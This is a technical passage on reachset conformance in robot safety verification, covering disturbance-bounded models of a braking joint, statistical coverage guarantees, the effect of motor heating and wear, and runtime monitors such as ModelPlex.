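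The relation does not constrain the order in which the robot passes through the outputs. In an example by Roehm and colleagues, the real system swings back and forth between −0.5 and 0.5, while every path of the model stays constant at some value between −1 and 1. No path of the model resembles the real motion, but the model's set of possible outputs always contains the real output. A proof that the model's output never reaches 1.2 therefore also holds for the real system, but a proof that the output never changes holds only for the model.

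To build such a model, an engineer can add a bounded disturbance w to the equations. For the stopping joint, with the braking torque counted as negative, this gives

2.7 ω′ = −90 + w, with w between −b and b

Suppose the joint stops after 0.52 to 0.56 radians in 200 recordings. Dividing 48.6 joules by these distances gives average braking torques of 93.5 to 86.8 newton-metres, so b = 3.5 is just large enough to cover all the stops. The proof must then show that the joint stops in time for every w in this range. This is a safe way to prove that the joint can stop in time, as long as the range includes everything that can weaken the brakes. A bound of 3.5 does not cover the derated motor, which needs b = 45.

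Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, 2021) fitted disturbances like this to a real six-joint arm. They searched for the smallest disturbance ranges that still contain every measurement. They recorded 33 minutes of motion and treated each sampling instant as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. They left out motions that would exceed the maximum motor current, so the data don't show what the arm does at that limit. Their controller constraints also assume fixed peak torques (75.5 newton-metres for four joints and 20 for the other two), which a hot, derated motor might not reach.

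Adding the communication delay and the filter that estimates speed to the model reduced the disturbance it needed for the first joint, an unexplained acceleration, from 2.2 to 0.76 rad/s². When Liu and colleagues designed controllers from the models without delay, the gains were too high and the real arm became unstable. They explain that reachset conformance doesn't transfer stability from the model to the robot, and that the recordings hadn't excited the missing dynamics enough. Their remedy is to run each new controller on the robot, add any motion the model doesn't cover to the data, and refit the model. Applying this remedy to heat would mean running the robot until it is hot.

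### Why recordings of a cool robot aren't enough

Tests can disprove conformance but can't prove it, because nobody can try every command in every condition. Roehm and colleagues look for a measurement outside the model's range, even after allowing for sensor error. A single stop at 1.08 radians would disprove the model with b = 3.5. Without such a measurement, the proof covers the recorded runs. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) describes the aim as transferring verification results to "all previous observations" of the system.

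Statistics can extend this to future runs under similar conditions. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show that the expected chance that the fitted model contains a new run is at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

where d is the number of fitted ranges and n the number of recordings. With one range and 200 recorded stops, this is 99.5%. They also tested the method on data from a KUKA industrial robot. With seven ranges and 200 recordings, the formula promises about 97%, and the model covered about 98% of new runs. But each run lasted only half a second, far too short for a motor to heat up noticeably.

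The formula requires the recordings to be independent samples of the conditions in which the robot will work. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold "under changed operating conditions". If all 200 stops come from a cool, new robot without a load, the 99.5% applies to such a robot. A load that raises the inertia to 3.5 kg·m² lengthens the stop from 0.54 to 0.70 radians, or to 1.40 with the derated motor. Recording thousands more cool, unloaded stops would bring the figure closer to 100% but add no information about stops with a load or a derated motor. Wear is even harder to sample, because a team can heat a motor in an afternoon but can't reproduce five years of gearbox wear that quickly.

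Making the disturbance large enough for every condition is safe but can make the model useless. To contain the hot, loaded stop, b would have to be about 55 newton-metres, and the model would then allow the joint to stop anywhere between 0.33 and 1.40 radians. A better model includes temperature and load in its equations and keeps a small disturbance for the rest. A designer could also use separate disturbance ranges for a few conditions, such as cool and hot motors. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does something similar for robots that touch objects, with different ranges for different modes of motion.

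### Monitoring the assumptions while the robot runs

A runtime monitor checks whether a proof's assumptions still hold while the robot is working. ModelPlex, an established method, derives this check from the model itself. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that the proof shows every state the model can reach from a safe start is safe, while the monitor checks whether the model could have moved from one measured state to another. If it could, the proof covers the new state too. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes a model monitor, which checks the physics in this way, from a controller monitor, which checks whether the software's decisions follow the verified rules. A learned policy could pass the controller monitor on every step while the robot's motors overheat.

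A model monitor can't detect missing braking torque until the robot brakes. For the stopping joint with b = 3.5, the speed should fall by 0.32 to 0.35 rad/s in the first 10 milliseconds of braking. A motor derated to 45 newton-metres slows it by only 0.17 rad/s, so the monitor can detect the problem almost at once. But by then the joint is already moving at 6 rad/s and needs 1.08 radians to stop.

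The robot therefore also needs to monitor the causes of weak braking. If the drive's derating rule is known, the software can calculate the available braking torque τ_b from the motor's temperature and limit the speed to

ω_max = √(2 τ_b d/J)

where d is now the distance available for stopping and J the inertia. With 0.54 radians available, the limit is 6 rad/s for a cool motor and 4.2 rad/s for one derated to 45 newton-metres. Motors usually heat up over seconds or minutes, which leaves time to slow down first. The calculation should use the winding's temperature, which can be well above that of the case where the sensor often sits.

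Comparing requested with measured current reveals clipping and derating within milliseconds, but only when the request exceeds what the drive can deliver. It doesn't reveal a stripped gear, because the motor can draw the right current without moving the joint. A short test stop checks everything from the drive to the gear. For example, braking from 1 rad/s at 90 newton-metres takes 0.03 seconds and 0.015 radians. This test won't show whether the supply can absorb the energy of a fast stop, and an overcurrent or overvoltage trip can happen too quickly for any monitor to prevent.

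A monitor also needs a safe response. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses ModelPlex to detect deviations from the model and respond safely to them. If the response to a hot motor is an emergency stop, a separate proof must show that the robot can stop in time with the torque a hot motor can produce. A mechanical brake that engages when the power fails lets the robot stop without the motor, but the model must then include the brake's torque and wear.
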